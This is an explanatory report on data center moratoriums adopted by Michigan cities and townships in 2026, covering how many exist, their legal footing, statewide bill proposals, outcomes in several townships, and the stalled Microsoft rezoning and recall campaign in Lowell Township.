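The news outlet MLive found 51 cities and townships that had passed data center moratoriums. Together they covered 1,466 square miles, according to *As data center moratoriums stack up* (2026), which Macomb Daily carried on April 28. A month later, WKAR gave MLive's figure as "over 1,500 square miles", which may be an updated total or a loose rounding.

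MLive counted moratoriums that a board or council had passed. It described Lowell Township's as still under consideration, so the 51 presumably don't include it. They presumably don't include Detroit either, where the city council had asked the mayor in March for a two-year pause. Detroit covers about 139 square miles, so a pause there would have raised the total area by nearly a tenth.

MLive described the moratoriums as currently in place but did not explain how it checked for expired ones. The shortest it found lasted 90 days. That may have been Mason's, which was due to end by March 15, according to the online dataset *Michigan Moratoria* (2026). But MLive also called its total "almost surely an undercount", and a small township can easily adopt a moratorium without press coverage.

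### What the square miles measure

Each moratorium covers about 29 square miles on average. Federal surveyors divided most of Michigan into 36-square-mile squares, six miles on a side, and many townships still have those borders. The average is somewhat lower because the list includes cities, which are usually smaller.

MLive, in other words, added up the whole territory of each government. That includes houses, parks, lakes and farms that no developer had asked about. *Michigan Moratoria* identifies a possible data center site in four of the townships with a pause:

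- Howell Township: more than 1,000 acres
- York Township: 412 acres
- Dundee Township: about 350 acres
- Springfield Township: about 84 acres

These sites total about 1,850 acres, or just under 3 square miles. Four standard-size townships cover 144 square miles, about 50 times as much. Most places in the dataset had no identified site.

Michigan has about 56,500 square miles of land, so 1,466 square miles is 2.6% of it, close to MLive's figure of 2.5%. MLive and others compared the area to Rhode Island, but this makes it sound larger than it is. The comparison also works only if Rhode Island's waters are included, since the state has just over 1,000 square miles of land.

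But the percentage may understate how much the pauses matter to developers. A hyperscale campus needs a large site with access to a lot of power, which rules out much of the state. The pauses also cluster where developers have been active. Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor and the Saline Township data center, had 14 of the 51. If those 14 were average in size, they covered about 400 square miles, more than half the county.

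Sarah Mills, a University of Michigan planning professor, told MLive that more than 1,300 Michigan governments have zoning power. The 51 were about 4% of them.

### Other counts

Counts by other groups range from 18 to 56. The sources include news outlets, a law firm (Dykema's *Can You Still Develop a Data Center in Michigan?*, 2026) and a small township (Burt Township's *Planning Commission Minutes*, 2026). The lowest count, 18, comes from French's Bridge Michigan article, *Survey* (2026). An early count from WKAR (2026) shows how quickly the number grew that spring.

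| Date in 2026 | Source | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Bridge Michigan | At least 19 | Communities that had passed or proposed a moratorium |
| February 27 | WKAR | At least 27 | Communities with an active moratorium |
| April 28 | MLive | 51 | Cities and townships that had passed one |
| April 28 | Burt Township | 56 | Townships with one |
| April 29 | *Michigan Moratoria* | 34 | Entries of all kinds, including proposals |
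| June 29 | Michigan Public | At least 52 | Communities that had enacted one |
| August 25 | Dykema | More than 50 | Communities that had "hit pause" |
| September 22 | French | At least 18 | Local governments that had voted for or proposed one |

The Burt Township figure came from Rod Lowe, a planning commission member, and his source is not in the minutes. If he was right, the statewide total was higher than MLive's, because he counted only townships. The commission then voted to propose its own moratorium, which would last until the township approved a new zoning ordinance.

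French's number is lower than the one Bridge Michigan had published seven months earlier, but it is probably out of date and isn't evidence that communities were dropping their moratoriums. Dykema's figure may also be old, since the firm repeated the Rhode Island comparison from the spring.

A University of Michigan survey suggests that all these counts are too low. The university's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) asked local governments whether they had a moratorium on large-scale data centers, and 39% said yes while another 33% said they were considering one (CLOSUP, *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium*). The *Spring 2026 Michigan Public Policy Survey* ran from March 30 to June 9 and received responses from 1,328 jurisdictions, or 72%, according to French.

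If all 1,328 had answered that question, 39% would be about 520 governments, ten times MLive's count. The real number is lower because governments that don't plan or zone were told to skip the question, and CLOSUP's table doesn't show how many answered. But for 39% to equal MLive's 51, only about 130 governments could have answered, which seems too few for a survey of this size. MLive probably missed many moratoriums. Some officials may also have counted informal pauses or expired moratoriums, so the survey is not good evidence that there were hundreds.

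The survey is more useful for showing where the pauses were:

| Group | Share reporting a moratorium |
|---|---|
| Southeast Lower Peninsula | 64% |
| Southwest Lower Peninsula | 42% |
| Upper Peninsula | 17% |
| Northern Lower Peninsula | 11% |
| More than 30,000 residents | 59% |
| Fewer than 1,500 residents | 19% |

Larger communities were about three times as likely as the smallest to have a moratorium, so moratoriums probably covered a larger share of Michigan's people than of its land.

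### How long the pauses last

*Michigan Moratoria* gives a start date and a length for 22 pauses by cities, townships and villages. Eleven were for about six months and eight were for a year. The other three were for 90 days in Mason, four months in Lenox Township and two years in Manchester Township.

With terms this short, any count goes out of date quickly. Fourteen of the 22 moratoriums were due to end by the end of September 2026 unless extended. Some local governments, including Howell Township, have extended theirs.

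New moratoriums were replacing some of those that ended. Richland Township, near Kalamazoo, adopted one in November, according to *Richland Township approves temporary bans on new data centers* (Penn, 2026). Later that month, every board member present voted for a one-year moratorium in Alpena Township, in northeastern Michigan, according to *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (The Alpena News, 2026). Nobody appears to have published a full statewide count in the fall, so it is unclear whether the total was rising or falling.

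### What they cover, and why

Many moratoriums apply only to data centers, but Richland also paused battery storage projects, as Oshtemo Township had done. Allendale Charter Township introduced an ordinance in May that also includes solar and wind projects. Garfield Township, near Traverse City, paused data centers and cryptocurrency mining for a year on August 25.

Garfield Township adopted a detailed process for imposing moratoriums before it imposed this one, so that it would be easier to defend in court. The moratorium put a small data center proposed on Sybrandt Road on hold for at least 12 months, Milligan reported. The cities of Northville and Saginaw had no applications when they adopted their moratoriums in January 2026.

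Local governments with no proposed data center acted for various reasons. Clark Township, in the Upper Peninsula, adopted a one-year pause in June 2025, well before most others, after a dispute over noise from a bitcoin mine in nearby Dafter Township. Hayes Township, in the northern Lower Peninsula, worried that a developer might want the site of the former Big Rock Point nuclear plant.

A moratorium can also be a step toward allowing data centers. Mason's moratorium gave the city time to create a "Technology Innovation" zoning district for them. In The Mining Journal's *How easily could a big data center set up in rural Michigan* (2026), Mills suggested that communities use their pauses to plan for industry in general, because Michigan had not had much industrial development "in a while".

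Two of the moratoriums in the dataset came from a tribe and a utility rather than from township zoning. On April 7, the board of the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians banned AI data centers on tribal lands until a future board lifts the ban, which it can do only after studies of the effects on energy, the environment and cultural resources. On April 22, the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority began a 12-month pause on agreeing to supply water to data centers. A utility's pause could hold up a project even if the local township had approved it, and the City of Lowell could hold up Microsoft's campus in the same way.

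### Proposals for a statewide moratorium

On February 26, 2026, Republican and Democratic members of the Michigan House introduced three bills to pause approvals of new "enterprise" data centers until April 1, 2027, WKAR reported. The state's tax exemption uses the same term for large data centers, so the pause might not have applied to smaller ones.

One of the bills, from Representative Dylan Wegela, would have stopped the Michigan Public Service Commission from giving approvals. Consumers Energy needs the commission's approval to serve each of its largest new customers, so the bill could have delayed the Lowell campus even if the township had already rezoned the land.

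State senators proposed a separate one-year moratorium and also proposed bills that would let projects go ahead under stricter requirements, according to Michigan Public. On June 23, a few dozen data center opponents rallied in Lansing for a pause. They were concerned about water and energy use and about who would clean up obsolete data centers, according to *Michigan lawmakers continue call for data center moratorium* (Jackson, 2026).

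The bills also faced a possible veto. A spokesperson for Governor Gretchen Whitmer said in February that any legislation preventing economic growth and job creation "would be vetoed", according to Planet Detroit. By late April, the House package had made no progress, according to MLive.

Neither chamber's moratorium appears to have become law by early December. Any bill not passed by the end of the month will expire with the two-year legislative session. Supporters could try again in January, when Whitmer's successor takes office, but they would need a new end date because the one in the House bills would be only three months away.

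French reported that a majority of local officials in the University of Michigan survey wanted tighter statewide rules, and that fewer than one in five thought large data centers were worth their costs. Among officials from rural communities, 12% thought so, compared with 40% from urban ones. The results do not show that officials wanted a statewide moratorium, because the questionnaire, CLOSUP's *Michigan Public Policy Survey (MPPS) Local Government Fiscal Tracking Survey* (2026), covered state standards for things like water use, electric rates and health effects but did not mention a statewide pause.

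### The national picture

Local governments across the United States have adopted similar pauses, mostly in 2026. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023 as of the end of June. On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, according to Jackson and Bernard (2026), in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*. She acted by executive order, without waiting for the legislature to pass a bill.

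## Can a pause or a refusal stop a data center?

A moratorium can delay a data center, but it doesn't give a township the right to refuse one afterward. Refusing a rezoning is a stronger tool, but results have been mixed. Voters in Augusta Township blocked a campus in August 2026 by overturning its rezoning. When Saline Township's board refused a rezoning, the developer sued, the township settled, and work began on a $16 billion campus.

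### How long can a moratorium last?

Michigan has no fixed time limit for most zoning moratoriums. If a landowner sues, the court considers whether the pause is reasonable, given the township's purpose and the work it has to do. Christopher Patterson, the municipal lawyer, told Michigan Public that moratoriums of six months to a year are generally defensible.

Few rulings directly address how long a moratorium can last. In 2005 a federal appeals court upheld a 182-day moratorium in Van Buren Township as "of a reasonably short duration", according to Michigan State University Extension. In 2009 the Michigan Court of Appeals upheld one in Orion Township that ran for 300 days, including an extension. The judges noted that it lasted less than a year and that applicants could ask for a waiver, according to the Ellington Township ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.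 A six-month moratorium is therefore well supported, but a full year is somewhat longer than either court upheld.

In 2002, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a much longer pause, a 32-month moratorium, was not automatically a "taking", for which the Constitution would require the government to pay the landowner. A pause that long could still break Michigan zoning law, even if it satisfies the federal Constitution.

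The township also needs a genuine reason. Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities, told Michigan Public that it was perfectly reasonable to pause while writing rules for a use the zoning doesn't cover. A township weakens its case if it makes little progress or keeps extending the pause. Ellington Township's two moratoriums were set to suspend its wind energy rules for most of two years in total, and the township had not amended those rules when Judge Thomas Ludington ruled.

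Michigan courts presume that a zoning ordinance is valid, according to Dalton and Tomich's *What Are Zoning Moratoriums?* (2026), an explainer from a land use law firm. A landowner who challenges one has to prove that the restriction is arbitrary or serves no reasonable public interest. That favors townships, although the Michigan Court of Appeals remarked in 1983 that courts do not regard moratoriums favorably.

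A short moratorium may also end before a court can hear a challenge to it. Michigan State University Extension repeats an old joke that a moratorium should be shorter than the time it takes to sue and get a court date. The six-month pause that Lowell's board rejected was about as long as the one the federal court upheld in 2005, so its length alone would have been easy to defend.

### Do townships clearly have the power to pause?

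Lawyers on both sides generally accept that Michigan townships can adopt moratoriums, but they disagree about where the power comes from because no statute expressly grants it. Varnum, which advises data center developers, acknowledged that courts have upheld some pauses. Its National Law Review article *Michigan's Data Center Moment* (2026) described a moratorium as either "a shield" or "a sword", because some communities use one to review their rules and others to discourage a project they oppose. Even the wind company that sued Ellington Township conceded that townships may adopt moratoriums, but it objected to how Ellington adopted its own.

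Dalton and Tomich trace the power to impose a moratorium to the Zoning Enabling Act's section on interim zoning ordinances. An interim ordinance can last one year, and the local government can renew it for up to two more. If that section covers data center moratoriums, a township could keep one in place for up to three years.

The Michigan Legislature created interim ordinances for use while a community prepares an "initial zoning ordinance". Lowell and Meridian already have zoning, so that provision fits them poorly.

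Benton Township, southwest of Lansing, adopted a one-year interim ordinance that blocked a solar project while the township prepared its own zoning to replace the county's. In *Sandstone Creek Solar, LLC v Township of Benton* (2021), the Michigan Court of Appeals rejected two of the developer's main arguments. It held that voters could not petition for a referendum on an interim ordinance. It also refused to suspend the ordinance during the lawsuit, because money could compensate the developer for its losses and the developer had acquired its interest in the land knowing that the county's zoning did not cover solar projects.

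The ruling was only a partial victory for the township. According to Detroit Business Law's *Michigan Court of Appeals Affirms Power of Township to Prevent Development* (2021), the judges revived two claims, that the moratorium was improper and that it was exclusionary zoning, because the trial court had dismissed them without warning the developer. The appeals court did not decide whether either claim was right.

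A township that already has zoning has to rely on its general powers instead, which leaves more room for dispute if it takes shortcuts. Ludington declared Ellington's moratorium void, so the township had to consider the wind company's application under its existing rules. Those rules set no deadline for a decision, and Ludington did not impose one.

A wind developer also won in trial court against Speaker Township, in eastern Michigan, in a dispute over a moratorium on permit applications. The court granted a writ of mandamus, which orders officials to perform a legal duty. The township appealed, but the Court of Appeals dismissed the case as moot in June 2025, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Algonquin Power (MI Energy Devs.) LLC v. Township of Speaker* (2025). These cases lend some support to the Garfield Township supervisor's warning about hasty moratoriums, but both involved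 wind projects.

### When does a refusal become an unlawful ban?

A township that refuses a data center has to consider the rule against exclusionary zoning. The Michigan Legislature barred any zoning ordinance or decision that has the effect of "totally prohibiting the establishment of a land use" where there is "a demonstrated need" for it. A developer challenging a refusal would have to deal with these questions:

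1. **Does the township exclude the use everywhere?** Refusing one site is not a total ban if the zoning allows data centers somewhere else in the township.
2. **Is there a demonstrated need?** The need can be in the township itself or in the surrounding area within Michigan.
3. **Is there a suitable place for it?** A township may exclude a use if it has no appropriate location, or if the use is illegal.

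The second question is the hardest to answer for data centers. Homier told Bridge Michigan that it was not yet clear whether they met the test. He asked whether Michigan needed them or was "just getting these facilities because of tax breaks". A developer could point to the companies seeking sites and power contracts in the area. A township could reply that this demand doesn't show a local need, since a data center can serve customers hundreds of miles away.

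Lowell would have trouble arguing that it has no suitable place for a data center. Its officials spent decades planning to develop Covenant Business Park, which is beside a highway and will have new water and sewer lines. Whether the township excludes data centers everywhere depends largely on what it does with its draft ordinance. If it opens another suitable district to them, it could refuse Microsoft's site with much less risk than if it allowed them nowhere.

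A moratorium also excludes a use everywhere, but only temporarily. The Benton Township ruling left open whether a temporary exclusion can count as exclusionary zoning. A short pause with a clear end date is easier to distinguish from a ban than one a board keeps renewing.

Townships can also discourage data centers with strict rules. Kathryn Stegink, a Grand Rapids attorney, told Bridge Michigan that townships can limit noise, building height, acreage and nighttime glare, as long as the limits don't amount to a ban. There is no clear line between strict limits and a ban. A developer could meet a tough noise limit by building a quieter data center, but rules that no project could meet might be a ban in practice.

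### What happened when Saline Township refused?

Saline Township's refusal to allow a data center failed, though no court ruled it unlawful. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked the township to rezone farmland for the project. The board voted no, and Related Digital sued, claiming exclusionary zoning.

Some residents also sued, including people who hoped to sell their land for the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Michigan township sued by AI data center builder and disgruntled residents*. The township settled to avoid a long court fight.

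The settlement required the township to let the project go ahead. In return, Related Digital promised to invest $10 million in the township, protect local water and create a fund to eventually dismantle the data center, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center*. The $10 million is less than 0.1% of the project's $16 billion cost. The noise limit and closed-loop cooling requirement may matter more to neighbors than the money.

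The township also had to approve a property tax break for the project it had tried to refuse, though it had some control over the size of the break. The companies offered a valuation of $43 billion, but the township used the $4.8 billion figure from the settlement, which made the tax break much smaller. The board also added a "clawback", which lets local governments demand the money back if the developer breaks certain promises.

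Leaders broke ground in early June 2026 on the campus, which is for Oracle and OpenAI. FOX 17 reported that it would be Michigan's largest data center.

The case shows that a developer can sue after a refusal and get its project through a settlement, but it doesn't establish that Michigan townships must accept data centers. No judge decided whether Saline Township had excluded them everywhere, whether the area needed one, or whether the farmland was suitable, and the township might have won if the case had not settled.

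The township also might have lost in court, and settling let it set terms that a judge might not have ordered. A small township has to consider the cost of a trial, while a company planning to spend billions can easily afford one. That difference could pressure a board to settle even if it has a good legal case.

Lowell could face a similar threat. Franklin Partners owned Covenant Business Park when Microsoft applied, and a landowner is often in the best position to challenge a zoning decision. Neither company has publicly threatened to sue.

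### What happened in other townships?

Eight other townships show what can happen at different stages of a project:

| Township | Local action | Outcome or latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Howell | Six-month pause in November 2025 | Developers withdrew on December 8, 2025 |
| Lyon | Pause in spring 2026, after conditional approval | Final site plan due before planners on September 14, 2026 |
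| Solon | Pause to write rules | Hearing on a fifth draft set for June 24, 2026 |
| Cascade | Pause | Among the townships with moratoriums as of June 2026 |
| Dorr | 12-month pause | Microsoft supports the pause and owns land there |
| Van Buren | Site plan review | Planners approved Google's campus on October 14, 2026 |
| Augusta | Board approved a rezoning | Voters overturned it in August 2026 |
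| Delhi | Resolution opposing a project | Board asked developers to stop on October 30, 2026 |

### Howell: a pause that did not cover the application

Howell Township looks like the clearest success for a moratorium, because the developers withdrew their rezoning request less than three weeks after the board adopted one. They said they wanted to "honor the current moratorium" and give the township time to write thoughtful rules, Bridge Michigan reported.

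But Howell Township's moratorium covered only future applications, so it did not apply to the pending rezoning request (Mathews, 2025, *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township*). At the same meeting, the board scheduled a public hearing on the rezoning for December 8 so that residents and the applicant would get an answer.

The Howell Township board was likely to reject the proposed AI data center. The township and county planning commissions had both recommended denial that week, almost 60 people spoke at the board's meeting, and many residents threatened a referendum. The developers had offered to use closed-loop cooling, pay into an escrow account and buy homes within 1,000 feet for 1% more than their appraised value. They withdrew on the day the board was due to vote, according to WXYZ's *Vote won't happen Monday for proposed AI data center in Howell Township*.

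Withdrawing also let them avoid a formal denial, which would have made them wait a year to reapply. The moratorium gave them a polite reason to withdraw, but the opposition and the coming vote probably mattered more.

The moratorium did not stop the original request, but it may have had more effect after the developers withdrew. Any new request would have counted as a future application and fallen under the moratorium, which the township later extended, so the pause could have kept the project from returning.

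### Lyon: a pause that came too late

Lyon Township's moratorium did not affect Project Flex, which had received unanimous conditional site plan approval in September 2025.

The developer, Verrus, still needed final approval, but the township had limited grounds to refuse at that stage. Verrus submitted what it believed was its final plan for the 172-acre site, and the planning commission was due to consider it on September 14, 2026, according to *Project Flex Developer to Go Back Before Lyon Township Planners in September* (Rajkovic, 2026).

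Months of public pressure may still have improved the terms. In June, Verrus offered Lyon $10 million in community investment: $5 million for infrastructure, $3 million for education and job training, and $2 million for public safety. It also said it would make the campus quieter than the industrial zoning required and could accept a limit on water use. Saline Township got the same amount from its settlement, but Lyon received its offer without refusing the project or going to court.

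Packed meetings and the need for final approval are more likely reasons for the offer than the moratorium, which did not threaten Project Flex.

### Solon and Cascade: pauses to write rules

Some officials see a pause as a way to regulate data centers rather than stop them. After Sylvan Township, near Ann Arbor, adopted one, its supervisor, Amanda Nimke, told Bridge Michigan, "We clearly can't stop them, but we can control them."

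Solon Township, where some farmland was a possible data center site, used its pause this way. When the planning commission released its fifth draft in June 2026, the pause was nearly over and the commission still had to hold its hearing.

Cascade Township, which borders Lowell Township, also had a moratorium in June, according to FOX 17. The station's report did not describe the moratorium's progress, so Cascade is weaker evidence than Solon that pauses lead to rules.

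Small townships often struggle to write rules quickly. Brian Connolly, an attorney and assistant professor at the University of Michigan, told Planet Detroit that rural townships face a "significant resource constraint", and many cannot easily hire a planning consultant. A moratorium gives them more time to write the rules, but it doesn't provide money or staff.

The pause probably helped Solon by holding off applications while the township worked on its draft. It may not have been essential, since Lowell also produced a detailed draft without a pause.

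### Dorr: a pause the company supported

Microsoft owned land in Dorr Township, south of Grand Rapids, when the board considered its moratorium. The township's attorney had suggested six months, and Trustee John Tuinstra agreed because he thought a short pause would make the landowner and the state less likely to intervene.

Treasurer Sheila Reitz wanted to give the planning commission more time to write an ordinance. Four of the six members voting chose a 12-month moratorium, according to a Town Broadcast story by Young. Some of the more than 75 people who attended wanted more than a moratorium. One resident said he didn't want a pause because he didn't want the data center at all.

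Microsoft's representative, Jonah Miller, then told the crowd that the company supported the township taking its time. Microsoft had already held the land for about two years and may have preferred waiting another year to fighting the township.

Other developers may be less patient. Steve DelBianco, head of the tech industry group NetChoice, told Bridge Michigan, "We look for communities that want us." A reporter told WKAR in February that some companies would respond to a pause by going where the answer was "a resounding yes". A pause may therefore discourage a company that has other sites and needs to build quickly, but have little effect on one that already owns the land and can wait.

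The moratorium delayed any Microsoft application in Dorr but did not show that the township could refuse one. Microsoft's support for the moratorium suggests that the company still expected to build.

### Van Buren: a refusal with little legal room

Google planned a 1,000-megawatt campus on 282 acres in Van Buren Township, near Detroit's main airport. The planning commission approved the final site plan 5-1 on October 14, 2026, after nearly an hour of comments from supporters and opponents.

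By then the township had little discretion. Smotrich-Barr (2026) pointed out in *Google wins zoning approval for huge data center near Detroit airport* that local officials must approve a project that meets the rules.

The review still influenced the project. Several commissioners praised Google for working with the township to limit noise (House, 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*). The company had already obtained state wetland permits in August and approval of a 20-year power contract on October 1. It expected to start drawing electricity by late 2027.

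House described the campus as the second hyperscale data center set for construction in Michigan, after Saline Township's. That suggests construction of Project Flex had not started by mid-October.

A moratorium might have given Van Buren time to change its rules before Google applied. Adopting one after the application would have been riskier, as two Michigan cities found in August.

### Can a pause block an application already filed?

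Gibraltar, a city south of Detroit, is testing in court whether a moratorium can stop a data center. The developer Raeden applied to build a 100-megawatt data center on a former steel company's property, where the zoning permitted one, according to a city fact sheet. On March 9, 2026, after receiving the site plan, the city council adopted a one-year moratorium.

Raeden and the landowner sued in federal court on August 17. They argue that the city had to review the plan under the rules in force when they applied, and that the moratorium unfairly singled out their project. In March, Raeden's co-founder told Planet Detroit that he disliked litigation and that without community support "there's no reason for us to be here". The company now says its lawsuit is about the review process and is not aimed at the community.

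Connolly suspected that the developers were trying to get the city to negotiate, since the city might have to pay damages and legal fees if it lost. He said that moratoriums adopted after a new land use emerges usually hold up in court, and that it is natural for a local government to wait until a project seems likely before adopting one. But if Raeden wins, he said, other communities will hesitate to use them.

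In Wixom, a developer assembled 54 acres for an industrial park, then proposed a three-building data center there. The city adopted a six-month moratorium, and in July the council denied the developer a waiver. The developer sued on August 7, according to WHMI's *Developer Sues City of Wixom Over Data Center Moratorium*. It alleges that the city used its rough site plan to write rules that would prevent any data center, even though the zoning allowed one.

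That claim also covers the rules that follow the pause. By late August, Wixom was considering finishing its rules and ending the moratorium early, which could resolve the lawsuit. So a lawsuit can shorten a pause even if the developer never wins a ruling.

Both developers say their land already had the right zoning, which makes their position stronger than Microsoft's in Lowell. Microsoft asked the township to change its zoning, and a board has much more freedom to refuse such a change than to ignore an application for a permitted use.

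Lawsuits in other states have also had mixed results:

- **Texas:** Hill County repealed its moratorium in June 2026 after a developer sued, and adopted a new approval process instead, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026).
- **California:** A judge found that Imperial County had too little evidence of an immediate threat to justify an emergency moratorium, reported Dodd (2026), in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*.
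- **Tennessee:** A federal court largely dismissed a developer's lawsuit over Nashville's moratorium, reported Akers, in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*.

These outcomes depend partly on each state's laws, so they are a poor guide to how a Michigan court would rule. But the California decision illustrates why Michigan State University Extension tells townships to record specific findings about the threat they are addressing.

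### Augusta: voters overturned the rezoning

Augusta Township's board approved a rezoning for a $1 billion data center in July 2025. Residents collected enough signatures to force a public vote, and about 90% of voters voted to overturn the rezoning, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning*.

This is the clearest case of local action stopping a project, and it did not depend on a moratorium. The petition did, however, keep the rezoning on hold for about 13 months, longer than most Michigan moratoriums last. Unlike a moratorium, the petition ended with a decision on the project's zoning.

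After the vote, the developer could still propose another rezoning or sue over exclusionary zoning, as Related Digital did in Saline Township. A 90% vote shows how unpopular a project is, but it doesn't settle the legal questions about need and suitable land.

Lowell residents could use the same procedure if their board approved Microsoft's rezoning.

### Delhi: a refusal before any application

In late October 2026, the Lansing Economic Area Partnership and a Colorado company, Lighthouse Sustainability, proposed a data center of up to 1,000 megawatts in Delhi Township. They had not yet found a company to build it and said they were willing to drop the proposal if the public objected.

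Three days later, on October 30, the township board voted 6-0 to oppose the project and asked them to "cease all efforts", House reported. Supervisor Eddie Montemayor accused Lighthouse of "harassing our citizens with phone calls and deceitful mailers".

The board passed the resolution when there was no application to deny. The land needed a rezoning, so the board could have waited for that request and refused it. By acting early, the board let the developers know its position before they spent more money and gave them a chance to keep their promise to leave.

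Montemayor's statement that the board would not stand for data centers in the township also carried some legal risk, because a developer could cite it in a later lawsuit as evidence of a total ban. Objections limited to a particular site or design are easier to defend.

Neither a pause nor a refusal would stop every data center. The Ypsilanti Township board opposed one planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The university is exempt from local zoning because it is public, so the township could neither refuse nor pause the project. Township officials asked residents to contact state leaders instead.

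### How much can these cases show?

These nine townships cannot show how often moratoriums work. They are a small share of the Michigan communities that have dealt with data centers, and they received attention partly because their disputes were unusually heated. Most of the pauses are also too recent to judge, since a developer may wait for one to expire and then apply.

The cases probably don't include every success, too. If a company avoids a township because of its moratorium, the public may never learn that the company was interested. Bridge Michigan reported in February that the group Data Center Watch estimated local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects nationally. But that total includes projects that may still go ahead, and it doesn't separate the effect of moratoriums from that of protests, lawsuits and refused rezonings.

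No moratorium alone clearly defeated a pending project in any of the nine townships. Howell came closest, but its moratorium did not cover the pending application, which the board was about to vote on anyway. The stage a project had reached seems to have mattered more than whether the township adopted a pause. Augusta's voters and Howell's board could still refuse a rezoning, while Lyon and Van Buren were reviewing site plans they had little freedom to reject. Saline Township also refused a rezoning but gave way when the developer sued.

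## What has happened in Lowell Township since the vote?

Neither the planning commission nor the township board appears to have decided on Microsoft's rezoning request by early December 2026. The working group that the board created in May has drafted a data center ordinance, but the board has not adopted it. Opponents tried to recall three of the five members who voted against the moratorium, but the recall apparently did not make the November ballot.

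### The planning commission meeting on June 8

Three weeks after the board's vote, hundreds of people came to hear Microsoft present its plan to the planning commission. The meeting lasted nearly six and a half hours, FOX 17 reported. Microsoft spoke for almost an hour and the public for about three. The commission made no decision.

Microsoft's representatives said the company ran several hundred data centers worldwide and had worked in communities similar to Lowell Township. They also said the campus would not increase electricity costs for nearby residents. That goes further than the company's written commitment to pay its "fair share", and Microsoft can't guarantee it alone because state regulators set the rates.

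Nicole Ronda, a township resident, said data center companies were coming to Michigan because "they want our water, despite what they say". The cooling system Microsoft has described would use little water, so the evidence so far doesn't support her concern about the amount. But she was also saying she didn't believe the company, and another presentation was unlikely to change that.

It is unclear whether the three hours of comment counted as the formal hearing that state law requires before a zoning change. If they did, the commission could vote on a recommendation at any later meeting. Otherwise it would first have to publish notice and hold a hearing.

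### Where the application stands

The commission scheduled three more sessions on the project over the next seven weeks. Microsoft was due to attend a workshop on June 22 and the regular meeting on July 13, and Consumers Energy was due to attend a second workshop on July 27.

None of these sessions seems to have produced a decision. In a July recap of a public meeting, Microsoft said it was still considering whether to buy the land. It does not appear to have withdrawn its application since then, so the request is probably still pending.

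If the commission had recommended approval on July 27, the county's 30-day review would have ended in late August. The board could then have voted in September, two months before it saw the working group's draft.

News reports don't explain why that didn't happen. The commission may have been waiting for the draft, or Microsoft may have needed time to answer questions. Public pressure may also have contributed. Officials in Gaines Township had already tabled a decision on Microsoft's rezoning request there after hundreds of people protested, according to FOX 17.

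### The campaign to recall three board members

A recall election lets voters replace an official before their term ends. In Michigan, the official runs against any challengers, and the winner serves the rest of the term. Lowell Township's next regular board election is in November 2028, so a recall was the only way for opponents to vote members out sooner.

A group called Lowell Township Recall filed three petitions against Supervisor Jerry Hale and two each against Trustees Mark Anderson and William Thompson, FOX 17 reported. It accused all three officials of ignoring the community's concerns and putting Microsoft's interests first. On June 16, the Kent County Election Commission unanimously approved all seven petitions.

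This approval only gave permission to collect signatures. A county election commission checks whether the reason given on a petition is clear and factual, not whether the official did anything wrong. For example, Montcalm County's commission approved *Recall Petition Against Sidney Township Trustee Jed Welder* (2021), which stated in one plain sentence that Welder had voted against a wind energy ordinance on a particular date.

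Filing several versions of a recall petition against the same official is a sensible precaution, since Lowell's organizers would have needed only one approved version for each. In 2022, the Montcalm commission approved one wording against the supervisor of Maple Valley Township and rejected another, according to Montcalm County's *Recall Against John Schwandt, Maple Valley Township Supervisor* (2022).

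Hale, Anderson and Thompson had 10 days to appeal. FOX 17 reported that the group planned to start collecting signatures after that. That left about five weeks before the group's July 31 target for the November ballot.

Organizers needed signatures equal to 25% of the township's votes in the last election for governor, according to Ballotpedia's *Board of trustees recall, Lyon Township, Michigan (2022)*, which covers an earlier recall. Local news reports don't give the number for Lowell. Organizers in Augusta Township, which has slightly more residents, needed 934 signatures for each board member, according to Planet Detroit (2026), so Lowell's number was probably similar. A resident who wanted to remove all three officials would have had to sign three petitions.

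The separate online petition by Jessica S had 249 signatures and called for the recall of all five members who voted no. It could show support but not force an election. It also cited Green Charter Township, north of Grand Rapids, as a place where all seven board members "were recalled" over a battery plant. Voters there removed five members in November 2023, and the other two had resigned, according to Ballotpedia's *Township supervisor and board of trustees recall, Green Charter Township, Michigan (2023)*. The example still supports her main point, because the board lost most of its members over an industrial project.

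The two members who apparently supported the moratorium would have needed only two allies for a majority on the seven-member board, so Lowell's opponents could have changed the outcome of a future vote without replacing all five. Replacing Hale, Anderson and Thompson could have provided those two votes.

### What became of the petitions?

Lowell's recall petitions apparently did not reach the November ballot. In August, Bridge Michigan reported that at least 28 officials in eight communities had faced recall efforts over data centers, but that only one, Elaine Ferris of the Mason City Council, was expected to face a vote in November. The story did not mention Lowell, so it is unclear whether the organizers filed too few signatures, missed the deadline or gave up.

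Other campaigns ran into similar trouble:

| Community | Officials targeted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lowell Township | Supervisor and two trustees | Commission approved the wording, but the petitions apparently missed the November ballot |
| Mason | Mayor and one council member | Clerk rejected the petitions against the mayor; the council member's recall was due on the November ballot |
| Lyon Township | All seven board members | Missed the November ballot |
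| Augusta Township | All seven board members | Residents filed petitions, but these apparently missed the November ballot |
| Saline Township | Supervisor and other board members | The recall attempt failed |

The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* (1954) requires organizers to file all their signatures for a petition at once and bars the filing official from accepting more sheets later. Signatures more than 60 days old don't count, and the approved wording is valid for 180 days. If nobody appealed, the wording approved for Lowell on June 16 would expire around December 13.

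The next chance for a recall election is May 2027. The November deadline was 95 days before the election, so the May deadline would be around January 29 if the gap is the same. Any signatures organizers collected in Lowell over the summer are now too old. The required number of signatures will also change because the state elected a governor in November 2026.

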